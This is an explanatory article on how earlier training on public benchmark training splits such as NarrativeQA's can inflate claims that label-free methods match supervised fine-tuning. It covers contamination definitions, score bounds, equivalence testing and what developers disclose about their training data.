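# Training on public benchmark training splits, and what it does to comparisons with supervised methods

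## Training splits, test splits and what a comparison with supervised methods assumes

A benchmark for language models is a collection of questions with known answers, which its publishers usually divide into splits. Models learn from the training split, which includes the answers. Researchers reserve the test split for measuring performance, and many datasets add a small validation split for choosing settings. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) describes standard practice as assuming that the splits share no items and come from the same distribution. Under that assumption, a high test score means that a model can do the task on new items, since it cannot have memorised the test items.

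Question-answering datasets such as NarrativeQA, SQuAD and RACE have been on the web for years, including their training splits, and many developers have trained models on those splits before anyone evaluates the models. This particularly affects claims that a method using no human labels performs about as well as training on labels. If the model had already learned from the labels before the method was applied, they may account for some of the result.

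### The two methods and their common starting point

In supervised fine-tuning, a researcher adjusts an existing model's parameters to make the reference answer to each question in the training split more probable. The resulting model is the supervised baseline. A self-supervised method takes its training signal from unlabelled text or from the model's own outputs, and adds no human labels. For instance, it may reward whichever answer the model gives most often over many attempts.

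Both methods start from a base model, which here means the model as it stands before the method under study. (Elsewhere the phrase often means a model without any instruction tuning. A base model in the present sense may well be a finished chat model.) A convenient summary of the comparison is the gap recovered:

gap recovered = (self-supervised score − base score) / (supervised score − base score)

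With a base score of 30, a supervised score of 50 and a self-supervised score of 48, the self-supervised method recovers 18 of the 20 points, or 90% of the gap. Treating that figure as evidence that labels are nearly unnecessary assumes that only the supervised baseline used human labels. The assumption is safe when the base model's training data are open and known not to include the dataset's training split. For most models, nobody outside the developer can check this.

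The base score is often called "zero-shot". Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, define zero-shot evaluation as evaluation where the model has seen no examples of the task. People often use the term more loosely, to mean only that the prompt contained no worked examples.

### How a training split gets into a model

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. This text can include benchmark splits by accident. Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023) note in *NLP Evaluation in trouble* that C4, a widely used web corpus, contained test splits that a crawler had picked up from the code-hosting site GitHub, and a crawler can pick up a training file just as easily. Developers can also add splits deliberately, through instruction data. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task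 Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, list Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo among the models whose developers included instruction data in pretraining.

In the next stage, instruction tuning, developers train the model on requests paired with good responses. Large public instruction collections such as FLAN and P3 consist largely of older datasets rewritten as instructions, so a model may be trained on a reworded version of a benchmark's training split. Sainz and colleagues consider undisclosed exposure less frequent at this stage, because researchers are expected to document their tuning data. They add that exposure can also happen less visibly, when a developer tunes a model on text generated by an already exposed model, or when a company retrains a deployed model on what users type into it.

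A developer who trains on one benchmark's training set can also end up training on data from other benchmarks, perhaps without meaning to. *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) notes that the auxiliary training set for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, contains data from several other benchmarks, including RACE.

### NarrativeQA

NarrativeQA is a good running example because its construction keeps the splits unusually far apart. For *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge*, Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues (2018) collected books from Project Gutenberg and film scripts from the web, and matched each with its plot summary on Wikipedia. Amazon Mechanical Turk workers then wrote questions and answers from the summary alone. They were told to imagine testing students who had read the full story but not the summary, and the annotation site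 blocked copying. Each story has about thirty questions, and each question has two reference answers.

The training split has 32,747 questions on 1,102 stories, the validation split 3,461 on 115, and the test split 10,557 on 355. No story appears in more than one split, according to the dataset card on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data. A model trained on the training split can therefore learn what the questions and acceptable answers look like, but not the plots that test questions ask about. The answers are short, averaging 4.73 tokens (words or punctuation marks).

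Evaluators can pose the questions in two settings. In the summary setting, the model reads a summary of about 650 tokens. One question about *Ghostbusters II* is how Oscar is related to Dana, and the reference answer is "her son". The summary mentions that Dana Barrett has had a son, Oscar, so the task is close to looking the answer up. In the full-story setting, the model reads the whole book or script, around 60,000 tokens, without the summary. One question about *Jacob's Ladder* is what injury kills Jacob. The script shows an attacker driving a bayonet into his stomach early on, but a field doctor gives him up for dead only at the very end, so a reader has to connect two distant scenes.

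### Scoring a short answer

Exact match and F1 come from *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). Both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is the percentage of predictions identical to any reference answer. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It equals 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of the prediction's words that occur in the reference and recall R is the share of the reference's words that occur in the prediction. For each question, the evaluator takes the highest F1 over the available references, then averages over questions. This scoring method has hardly changed since, and *BOS Summary* (2026) gives the same formula for QuAC, a conversational dataset.

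ROUGE-L, which Lin devised for grading summaries in *ROUGE* (2004), also considers word order. It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Recall is the length of this sequence divided by the length of the reference, and precision is its length divided by the length of the prediction. When the two are weighted equally, the same formula combines them. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". "Police kill the gunman" scores 0.75 and "the gunman kill police" scores 0.5, although both share three words with the reference.

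Here is how some invented answers to the *Ghostbusters II* question fare against the single reference "her son":

| Answer | Correct? | Exact match | F1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| her son | yes | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Oscar is her son | yes | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Oscar is the baby son of Dana Barrett | yes | 0 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Dana is his mother | yes | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| her daughter | no | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

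A short wrong answer scores higher than two correct ones, so a model that has learned the dataset's terse style can gain many points without understanding the stories any better. The training split is the obvious place to learn that style.

Results on real systems support this. The original evaluation included a small neural network that was trained on NarrativeQA's question-answer pairs and saw only the question, without the story or summary. On the test split it reached a ROUGE-L of 13.15 out of 100. Simple retrieval methods, which searched the full story for the passage most similar to the question, got no higher than 6.50, and the best neural system with retrieved passages from the story got 14.03. The retrieval methods surely scored low partly because they returned fixed chunks of text in the wrong form for an answer, but that form is what the question-only network had learned from training.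 Human performance, which Kočiský and colleagues measured by scoring one reference answer against the other, was 57.02, so even two people who have both read the summary word their answers quite differently.

Later evaluators often replaced the original metrics (ROUGE-L, METEOR and two versions of BLEU) with F1. *LiteraryQA* (Bonomo, Gioffré and Navigli, 2025) checked how well such metrics rank systems. Two annotators graded seven language models' answers to 500 questions from NarrativeQA and another 500 from a cleaned subset of it. On NarrativeQA, the rank correlation between human grades and exact match, F1 or ROUGE-L was about 0.03. With seven systems, the confidence intervals are wide, roughly −0.5 to 0.5, so the result suggests a lack of evidence that the metrics work rather than proof that they fail.

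On the cleaned subset, NExtLong-8B had the highest F1 of the seven, 0.41, but the lowest grade from Prometheus 2, a language model built for grading answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest grade and an F1 of 0.28. Bonomo and colleagues also found that F1 and ROUGE-L are particularly sensitive to differences in length between the answer and the reference.

The test split also has faults, with 8 of its 177 books paired with the wrong summary or text. In the books that remained after filtering, a language model corrected 38% of the question-answer pairs, though many of the corrections were minor rewordings.

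### Three ways of having seen NarrativeQA before

A model has training-split exposure if its developers trained it, at any earlier stage, on the 32,747 training questions and their answers or on a reworded copy of them. If *Jacob's Ladder* is in the test split, such a model was not trained on the question about Jacob's injury, but it was trained on many similar questions.

Test-item contamination means that the model has trained on the question about Jacob's injury together with its answer, verbatim or paraphrased. The model can then answer from memory, so its score on that item no longer measures reading comprehension.

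Source-text exposure means that the model has trained on the script, or on the Wikipedia article about the film, but not on the questions and answers. For NarrativeQA this is close to unavoidable, since pretraining data usually includes Wikipedia. It should matter little in the summary setting, because the prompt already contains the text. It could matter a good deal in the full-story setting, because the workers wrote the answers from the summaries, and a model that remembers the summary can answer without reading the story. 44% of the answers appear word for word in the summary, compared with 30% in the story. Bonomo and colleagues included a closed-book setting, in which the model gets only the title of the work and must rely on what it remembers from training.

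Source-text exposure is also the least troubling of the three for a comparison between methods. If the self-supervised method and the supervised baseline start from the same base model, both have the same memory of the plots, and that memory contains no labelled questions. Training-split exposure is more troubling because it gives the self-supervised method labelled questions, which it is supposed to work without.

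### Is training-split exposure contamination?

Researchers agree that training on test items is contamination, but they disagree about training splits, and common definitions are ambiguous. The review *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) defines contamination as evaluation data entering model training, which leaves unclear whether a benchmark's training split counts as evaluation data.

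Zhou and colleagues use "benchmark leakage" broadly, to cover both test data and related data, and their main example is the training set. They deliberately trained four models on leaked splits, and they argue that exposure turns a zero-shot test into a much easier in-domain one. They advise developers to keep the training sets of mainstream benchmarks out of pretraining where possible. Li and Flanigan use "test data contamination" for exposure to test items and "task contamination" for exposure to training examples of the task.

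Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, do not count fine-tuning on a benchmark's training split as contamination. They define contamination as a leak of information that signals the correct answer to at least one test item. Fine-tuning on a training split gives no such signal, however much it raises the score, so they classify it as "prior task understanding", along with pretraining on related datasets. They add that prior task understanding may still violate the assumption behind a zero-shot claim. Their taxonomy is not fully consistent on this point, because they equate their notion of contamination with what Sainz and colleagues call annotation contamination, which explicitly includes exposure to training splits.

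Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues set aside the question of contamination and define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about the evaluation task during training. This includes exposure to a benchmark's training split, but it also covers practice on other datasets with the same question format, and even choosing pretraining data by how much it helps on a benchmark. They hold that the practice "is not a malpractice", and compare it to runners training at altitude before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which the organisers never banned. But they also show that it confounds comparisons between models that had different amounts of it. To correct for this, they give every model the same task-specific training before the test.

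Much of this disagreement is about terminology. The practical disagreement is that Zhou and colleagues want training splits kept out of training data, while Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues think policing this is hopeless. There is hardly any dispute about zero-shot claims, and Sainz and colleagues give the most usable rule. If a model has seen the test split, the experiment is void. If it has seen only the training or development split, comparisons with other models developed on the same splits are still valid, but claims of zero-shot or few-shot performance are not. Their example is GPT-4. OpenAI included part of the training set of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, in its training data, so its GSM8K score cannot be treated as a zero-shot result when compared with other models' scores.

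Under that rule, a claim that a self-supervised method matches a supervised baseline is only partly valid if the self-supervised model was exposed to the labeled training split. Their scores on the same test split can still be compared, because both systems have had the labels. But the result doesn't show what a model can achieve without labels, for the same reason that the zero-shot claim fails.

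## How earlier exposure can make a self-supervised method look equal to a supervised one

Earlier exposure to the training split can make the two methods appear equal without improving the self-supervised one. This happens when the model has already learned most of what the supervised baseline would otherwise have learned from that split.

Let S(b, e, m) be the score of model b, with exposure e, after method m. Exposure is 1 if developers trained the model on the dataset's training split before the comparison began, and 0 if they did not. The method is "none", "self" or "sup". The gap recovered then depends on exposure as well as on the model:

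G(b, e) = [S(b, e, self) − S(b, e, none)] / [S(b, e, sup) − S(b, e, none)]

Anyone asking whether labels are necessary wants to know G(b, 0). A researcher who works with an exposed model measures G(b, 1).

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced a similar ratio, "performance gap recovered", for a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels. That ratio's floor is the weak model's score, whereas the formula above uses the strong model's starting score.

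### A worked example

The scores in this table are invented.

| | Unexposed | Exposed | Points added by exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30 | 48 | 18 |
| After the self-supervised method | 38 | 54 | 16 |
| After supervised training | 55 | 56 | 1 |
| Self-supervised gain | 8 | 6 | |
| Supervised gain | 25 | 8 | |
| Gap recovered | 32% | 75% | |

The self-supervised method scores 17 points below the supervised baseline on the unexposed model, but only 2 points below it on the exposed model (54 against 56). A paper reporting only the exposed model's results would probably call the methods comparable, even though the self-supervised method is slightly less useful there, adding 6 points instead of 8.

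The gap recovered rises because exposure removes 68% of the supervised gain and only 25% of the self-supervised gain. It doesn't always rise. Suppose the label-free method mainly trains the model to answer in a few words, which it has already learned from the training split. The exposed scores might then be 48, 49 and 56, and the gap recovered would fall to about 13%. But the two methods' final scores would still be only 7 points apart instead of 17, so the methods would still look closer to a reader who compared only final scores.

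### Why each score moves

The base score rises because the model learns from the training split what acceptable answers look like. On NarrativeQA, learning this raised the score by a fair number of points even for a network that was given no stories.

The supervised score hardly moves because the baseline is now training on material the model has already learned from. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues saw this pattern when they fine-tuned 56 models on the same task data. Older models often started at chance level and made double-digit gains, while newer ones gained comparatively little, which suggests that the newer ones had already had a lot of similar training. Their correction for this assumes saturation, meaning that after enough task training, more of it makes no difference, so all models end up equally prepared. They take the older models' catching up as some evidence for the assumption.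 Saturation is why 55 and 56 in the table are so close.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of showing it the answers, follows a similar pattern. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning adds little when pretraining has already covered much of the harder material, and adds most when pretraining has covered a little of it, enough for the model to succeed sometimes. So partial exposure might increase what a label-free method adds.

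A label-free method can also amplify what a model learned earlier from labels. Test-Time Reinforcement Learning, which *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning* (2025) analyses, takes a majority vote over the model's own attempts and rewards the winning answer. If an unexposed model gives the correct answer in 20% of attempts and its most common wrong answer in 30%, the wrong answer wins the vote and training reinforces it. But if earlier exposure to labels has raised the correct answer's share to 40%, the correct answer wins, and training can push its share towards 100%.

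Such a method cannot supply information that the model lacks. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) demonstrates this with an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun. When the model had to pick the better of two poems without being told about the preference, the paper's label-free method did no better than random guessing. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) makes a related mathematical argument that a strong model without the relevant knowledge from pretraining just reproduces the systematic errors of its weak supervisor. A dataset's conventions about answers are also partly arbitrary, and a model can learn them through earlier exposure to the dataset.

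Burns and colleagues recognised this problem in their own experiments and called it "pretraining leakage". Their models' pretraining data very likely included simple science questions like those in one of their test datasets, which could make the relevant abilities artificially easy to elicit and the results too optimistic. They also offered some evidence that leakage does not explain all of the gains. When they used AlexNet, an older image classifier, to supervise vision models pretrained without classification labels, the vision models still significantly outperformed it. Gains from label-free or weakly supervised methods can therefore be real, but results from an exposed model cannot show how large those gains would be without the exposure.

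An ordinary base score doesn't rule out earlier exposure either. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) placed five copies of the test items from two benchmarks near the start of a 25-billion-token continuation of pretraining. By the end, the contaminated models scored about the same as clean ones. Both sets of models were then trained on the benchmarks' training splits, which contained none of the leaked items. After either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, the contaminated models again scored higher, by more than 2 points in all but one of the reported comparisons. This evidence is indirect here, because the leak consisted of test items and the reinforcement learning used correct answers. But it shows that later training can bring back an advantage that was not visible in the base model's score.

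### Unequal starting points and weak baselines

In the worked example, both methods start from the same exposed base model, which is the fairest of the flawed designs. Comparing 54 with 56 is a valid way to decide how best to improve this particular model. As a test of whether labels are necessary, however, the design is biased towards parity, because exposure brings the final scores closer together and usually increases the gap recovered.

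The problem is worse when only the self-supervised method has the exposed base model and the supervised score comes from an older system. With the invented numbers, the self-supervised method now scores 54 against the supervised system's 55, but on equal terms it would score 38. If the older system was also weaker in general and scored only 45, the exposed base model would beat it with 48, even without the self-supervised method. All of this bias favours the self-supervised method, and it mixes the effect of exposure with other improvements between model generations. The gap recovered has no clear meaning here either, because the two methods have no common base score.

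This can happen with real models. *The Flan Collection* (2023) compared Google's T5 language model with Flan-T5, a version of T5 instruction-tuned on more than 1,800 tasks. On some tasks, usually those with little training data, Flan-T5 with no further training beat a T5 fine-tuned for the task. Anyone who applied a label-free method to Flan-T5 could have reported a win over supervised training on those tasks, even if the method left the model's accuracy unchanged.

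A poorly trained supervised baseline biases the result in the same direction, even without earlier exposure. If supervised training on the unexposed model had reached 42 instead of 55, the gap recovered would have been 8 out of 12, or 67%. This mistake is easy to make. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned with a standard learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model's parameters), accuracy fell for Qwen 2, Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and two OLMo models, and they had to use a rate ten times smaller. With the standard rate, the supervised baseline for those models would have scored below the base model, so even a method that left the model unchanged would have appeared better than supervised training.

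Research on image classification ran into a similar problem years earlier. Semi-supervised methods learn from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones, and researchers compare them with a model trained on the labelled images alone. Laine and Aila reported that one such method cut the error rate from 34.85% to 12.36%. In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) gave the same method and the baseline equal tuning, with 1,000 trials each, and the method cut the error rate only from 20.26% to 16.37%. The improvement shrank from 22 points to 4, largely because the baseline was much better. Those researchers were trying to beat the supervised baseline rather than match it, but unequal tuning can distort either comparison.

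Under-reporting the base score also inflates the gap recovered. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models and found that most of them under-reported the starting model's score. This error adds the same number of points to the numerator and denominator of the gap recovered, which raises any value below 100%. If a careless evaluation gave the exposed base model 40 instead of 48, the gap recovered would rise from 75% (6 of 8 points) to 88% (14 of 16).

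### How far the unexposed score can be bounded

Suppose that a researcher has the exposed model's self-supervised score, 54, and wants to know what the method would have scored without exposure. Two assumptions give a range:

- Exposure never lowers a score.
- Exposure adds at most as much as supervised training adds to an unexposed model, which is 25 points in the example.

The first means that the unexposed self-supervised score is at most 54, and the second means that it is at least 54 − 25 = 29. The value in the table, 38, is within this range.

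But the range is too wide to be of much use. At 29 the method would have made the unexposed base model slightly worse, and at 54 it would have nearly matched supervised training. The gap recovered therefore ranges from −4% to 96%. This range always spans 100 percentage points, because the allowance for exposure is one full supervised gain and the gap recovered is a percentage of that same gain. The lower end is above zero only if the exposed model's self-supervised score is higher than the unexposed model's supervised score, so a tie between those two scores is compatible with a method that adds nothing.

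The 25 points have to come from an unexposed model of similar ability. The supervised gain on the exposed model is easy to measure, but it is only 8 points, which would give a range of 46 to 54 and exclude the correct value of 38. A researcher who has a comparable unexposed model would do better to run the self-supervised method on it directly. The bound is mostly useful to readers of other people's papers, who may find a published supervised result for an unexposed model but no self-supervised one.

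Neither assumption is entirely safe. The learning-rate problem described above shows that training on task data can lower accuracy. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues could fix this with a smaller rate, so it is probably reasonable to assume that exposure never hurts when training is done well. Exposure could also teach answer conventions that lower the model's score under a different prompt or metric.

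The assumption about the maximum effect looks weaker. Flan-T5's wins over fine-tuned T5 are direct counterexamples if "exposure" means the whole package of earlier task training, which is how models usually receive it. With a dataset's own split alone, the assumption is more plausible. It could still fail if the model had also trained on test items, because supervised training on the training split does not provide memorised test answers. (That difference may be small in practice: Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, found that reinforcement learning on a benchmark's training split scores nearly as high as on its test split.)

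A narrower estimate is possible if exposure adds as many points to the self-supervised score as to the base score. In the example, the estimate would be 54 − 18 = 36, close to the correct 38. Kocyigit and Yildirim's results are a reason for caution, because their leak added almost nothing to the base models' scores but more after further training.

### "No significant difference" is not equivalence

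Papers often claim that two methods perform equally well because the difference between their scores is not statistically significant. That is weak evidence if the test was too small to detect a real difference.

When each answer is either right or wrong, the standard error of an accuracy p measured on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 500 questions and an accuracy near 55%, that is about 2.2 points. If two systems have independent errors, the standard error of the difference between them is √(2.2² + 2.2²), or about 3.1 points. A measured difference of 54 − 56 = −2 points then has a 95% confidence interval from about −8 to +4, so it is not significant. But the interval also includes a deficit of 8 points, which is as large as the whole supervised gain on the exposed model, so the result does not rule out that the self-supervised method adds nothing.

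The gap recovered is even less stable, because exposure shrinks its denominator. If the exposed model's supervised score were 2 points higher or lower by chance, the gap recovered would be 60% or 100% instead of 75%. For the unexposed model, the same error would leave it between 30% and 35%.

Questions about the same passage are related, so reading-comprehension datasets often have fewer independent observations than questions. For this reason, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends standard errors that account for clustering. On DROP, which has many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the naive one, while on RACE's high-school questions it was only 10% larger. In NarrativeQA's test split, 500 consecutive questions might cover only 17 stories. For graded scores such as F1, Miller advises computing the standard error from the observed spread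 of question scores, since the formula for accuracy tends to overstate it.

To show equivalence, a researcher first declares a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The usual procedure, called two one-sided tests, must then reject both the possibility that the self-supervised method is worse by the margin or more and the possibility that it is better by the margin or more. With a 5% error rate for each test, this means checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. In the example, that interval runs from about −7 to +3. If the margin is 5 points, the study has shown neither equivalence nor a difference, because the interval extends below −5 and includes zero.

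Two scores can also differ significantly and still pass an equivalence test. *NOLLI* (2026) compared language models' accuracy on English and Korean versions of puzzles, using an equivalence margin of 10 points. All 12 models that scored above the floor passed the equivalence test. Four of them also showed a statistically significant difference between the languages in a separate test, of at most 4.8 points.

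Researchers need to choose the equivalence margin before seeing the results. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats a margin calculated afterwards only as a statement of which larger effects the data exclude. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found that none had a numerical margin declared in advance.

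The margin also has to be small compared with what supervision adds. With a margin of 10 points, the exposed base model in the example, which scores 48 with no further training, would count as equivalent to the supervised baseline at 56. No margin corrects for exposure. A large enough study could establish that 54 and 56 are equivalent for practical purposes, even though 18 points of the starting score both methods share came from labels.

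A paired analysis gets more out of the same questions. It takes the difference between the two systems' scores on each question, so the fact that some questions are hard for both no longer adds noise. What matters is how often one system is right and the other wrong. If that happens on 25% of questions, the standard error for 500 questions falls from 3.1 points to 2.2. The approximate number of questions required for an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test, adapted from Singh's formula, is

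n = (2.49 × √d / (margin − true difference))²

where d is the proportion of questions on which the systems disagree, and the true difference is taken without its sign. With a margin of 5 points, a true difference of 2 and 25% disagreement, this gives about 1,700 questions. An unpaired comparison would need about 3,400. With a margin of 2 points, no number of questions would be enough.

Averaging several answers to each question also helps. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that randomness in a model's answers typically adds more noise than the choice of questions does.

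These intervals still don't account for variation between training runs, and another run of the same method could give a different score. Singh found a related effect with two compression methods that use a random sample of text for calibration. Changing only that sample reversed which method scored higher in 5 of 8 comparisons. Comparing two training methods, rather than two particular models, therefore requires several runs of each.

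## What developers' papers and open training data show about which splits were used

Evaluation designers used to supply a training set along with the test set in most cases, so researchers rarely had to ask what a model had trained on. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes how this changed with web-scale data. Developers now choose their own training data and often keep it private, while other people design the tests. To find out whether a model was exposed to a benchmark's training split, researchers therefore have to read what its developer has published. Some developers name every dataset. Others publish only checks for test items, which would not find a training split, and many publish neither.

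### Mixtures that name their datasets

In *UnifiedQA*, Khashabi, Min and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned Google's T5 model on NarrativeQA and seven other datasets to build a single system for questions in four formats. NarrativeQA was the only dataset with free-form answers, which the model writes in its own words. Answers in SQuAD 1.1 and 2.0 are spans copied from the passage. RACE, ARC, OpenBookQA and MCTest are multiple choice, and BoolQ questions have yes-or-no answers. Each batch contained, on average, the same number of examples from each dataset, so about one training example in eight came from NarrativeQA.

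The model received each question followed by its passage, without any label naming the dataset or the format, and had to infer from the content what sort of answer to give. NarrativeQA's inputs averaged 564 tokens, so the passages must have been plot summaries and not whole stories. Anyone who later gives UnifiedQA a question and a plot summary is repeating the format it trained on. (The paper counts 65,000 NarrativeQA training examples, twice the size of the training split, presumably because each question appears once with each of its two reference answers.)

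Khashabi and colleagues reported UnifiedQA's results on its eight training datasets separately from its results on 12 datasets it had not trained on, and claimed generalisation only for the 12. Later researchers who used UnifiedQA to answer NarrativeQA questions could have seen from the list of training datasets that the model had already trained on NarrativeQA.

Google built its first FLAN model by rewriting 62 public datasets as instructions and tuning a 137-billion-parameter model on them, using at most 30,000 training examples from each. The appendix to *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) lists all 62. They include SQuAD 1.1 and 2.0, DROP, BoolQ, CoQA and QuAC, but not NarrativeQA or RACE.

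The appendix also shows how much a training example can differ from its original form. Wei and colleagues wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset, and up to three of these reversed the task. For a dataset of film reviews labelled positive or negative, a reversed template asks the model to write a review. A search for the dataset in its published format could easily miss examples rewritten this way.

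A split's name doesn't reliably show how it was used. StoryCloze, a test of choosing the right ending for a short story, has no training split, so Wei and colleagues set aside 1,671 of its 1,871 validation items for training. For BoolQ, they used the public validation split as their test set. If a researcher evaluated a model tuned on the whole FLAN mixture on StoryCloze's validation split, most of the test items would be ones the model had trained on. The only warning of this test-item contamination is in a table caption.

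For larger collections, the paper may not show which datasets were used for training. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022) introduced 1,616 tasks with written instructions. Its appendix names the tasks reserved for evaluation and refers readers to the dataset for the rest, so it does not show whether NarrativeQA is among the training tasks. One dataset can also supply several tasks. For example, one of the evaluation tasks uses SQuAD 2.0 and involves deciding whether a passage answers a question, but the appendix does not show whether the same passages appear in a training task under another name.

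### What holding out a whole cluster protects

Wei and colleagues wanted to claim zero-shot performance for a model trained on dozens of labelled datasets, so they needed a strict definition of an unseen task. Some earlier researchers had counted a dataset as unseen if it was missing from training. Under this looser rule, a model tested on SQuAD could have been trained on DROP and BoolQ, which also consist of questions about passages.

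For FLAN, Wei and colleagues sorted their datasets into twelve clusters by type of task, such as translation or reading comprehension. They counted a dataset as unseen only if the model had not trained on any cluster containing it. They therefore trained separate models to evaluate reading comprehension and translation, each without the cluster being tested. They also left out closely related clusters. For example, they excluded paraphrase detection when testing whether a model can tell that one sentence follows from another.

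Holding out a whole cluster keeps the test dataset's own training split, and most closely related datasets, out of instruction tuning. But which related datasets are excluded depends on how the clusters were drawn. CoQA and QuAC consist of conversational questions about a passage, but they are in a miscellaneous cluster, so they stay in the training data when reading comprehension is tested. OpenBookQA is classed as reading comprehension and ARC as closed-book question answering, although both are four-way multiple-choice tests that draw on science facts. With its own cluster held out, FLAN scored 77.4% on OpenBookQA, against 41.8% for the same model before instruction tuning. It's impossible to tell from the paper how much of that gain came from training on ARC.

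Even if the training tasks were perfectly separated from the test tasks, the instruction-tuned model would still have learned from human labels for other tasks. Those labels clearly helped. On SQuAD 1.1, the tuned model reached an F1 of 79.5 without any examples in the prompt, while the untuned model reached only 50.2 with a few examples.

Holding out a cluster protects only the evaluation of models trained without it. Wei and colleagues used a separate model for each cluster they evaluated, trained on data that excluded that cluster. If another developer trains a model on the whole mixture, none of the clusters is held out for that model.

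### Data that later developers inherit

Later developers reused these mixtures, often indirectly. The South Korean company Upstage tuned its SOLAR 10.7B-Instruct model partly on OpenOrca, a public collection of 2.91 million examples derived from FLAN data. It used at most 100,000 of them. Upstage removed material that overlapped with benchmarks, and *SOLAR 10.7B* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) lists the ten task names that were filtered out.

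Such filtering is awkward because one dataset can appear under several names. Of the ten names on the list, four refer to ARC, two to HellaSwag, two to GSM8K, and one each to DROP and Winogrande. A filter that matched only one of ARC's four names would have left the other three in place. Some of the names follow the numbered style of *Super-NaturalInstructions*, which suggests that the same dataset entered the collection by more than one route.

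Kim and colleagues reported their results on a public leaderboard of six benchmarks, including ARC, HellaSwag, Winogrande and GSM8K. Filtering out these four was a sensible priority, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to use the model to study reading comprehension. SQuAD and NarrativeQA are not on the filter list, which could mean either that the collection lacked them or that nobody removed them.

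| Training data | NarrativeQA | SQuAD | RACE | DROP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA's eight datasets | yes | yes | yes | no | Khashabi and colleagues |
| FLAN, 2021 mixture | no | yes | no | yes | Wei and colleagues |
| Super-NaturalInstructions, training tasks | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated | *Super-NaturalInstructions* |
| OpenOrca, as filtered for SOLAR | not stated | not stated | not stated | removed | Kim and colleagues |

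A "no" in this table covers only the named mixture, and the base model may already have been trained on benchmark data. SOLAR started from the weights of Mistral 7B, so Upstage's filter could not remove the effect of any benchmark data Mistral had used. Kim and colleagues also built their own mathematics data from only the MATH dataset, to avoid contamination with GSM8K. But they also tuned the model on Alpaca-GPT4, whose answers come from GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained on part of GSM8K's training set.

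Adding the filtered OpenOrca data to Alpaca-GPT4 raised SOLAR's GSM8K score from 52.2 to 57.3 but lowered its ARC score from 67.7 to 65.4. The filtering had removed the GSM8K tasks, so the gain must have come from other data in the collection. SOLAR may have benefited from training on other reasoning problems, or from knowledge passed on by a model that had been exposed to GSM8K. The published record isn't enough to separate these explanations.

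OpenAI's statement that it used the GSM8K training split is one of the few such disclosures that a closed developer has volunteered. Google made a related disclosure about Gemini, reporting a HellaSwag score after further training on web extracts tied to that benchmark's training set. Both developers chose what to reveal, so they may also have used training splits that they did not mention.

### Why overlap checks miss training splits

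Developers who keep their data private have more often published an overlap analysis. OpenAI published one for GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, where Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) concluded that contamination had a minimal effect on most datasets. They marked a result with an asterisk or left it out if they thought contamination might be inflating the score.

Wei and colleagues followed the same procedure for FLAN. A test item counts as dirty if any run of about 13 consecutive words in it also appears in the pretraining corpus, and as clean otherwise. The developer then compares the model's score on the clean items with its score on all items. A lower score on the clean items would suggest that memorised material is inflating the result.

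Only 61 of 9,536 test items in DROP and 106 of 11,873 in SQuAD 2.0, both reading-comprehension datasets, were clean. Wei and colleagues inspected the matches by hand, as Brown and colleagues had done for GPT-3, and found that the matching words were only in the passage for 99.6% of DROP and 97.2% of SQuAD 2.0. The question and its answer both matched in five SQuAD items and in no DROP items. The training data therefore contained the articles but hardly any of the questions, which is source-text exposure. The GPT-3 analysis had reached the same conclusion about such datasets.

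The clean subsets were too small to show much. FLAN's F1 on DROP was 33.0 on the 61 clean items and 22.4 overall, whereas contamination would tend to make the overall score higher than the clean one. Wei and colleagues warn that the clean items may differ from the rest in other ways, and that matching 13-word runs probably flags many harmless items.

These analyses are reasonable evidence about test items but no evidence about training splits, because nobody searched for training items. If a web crawler had picked up a file with all 32,747 of NarrativeQA's training questions and answers, the results would have been much the same. The analysis searches the corpus for the wording of each test question, and the test questions are about different stories, so the file would produce few matches beyond stock phrases.

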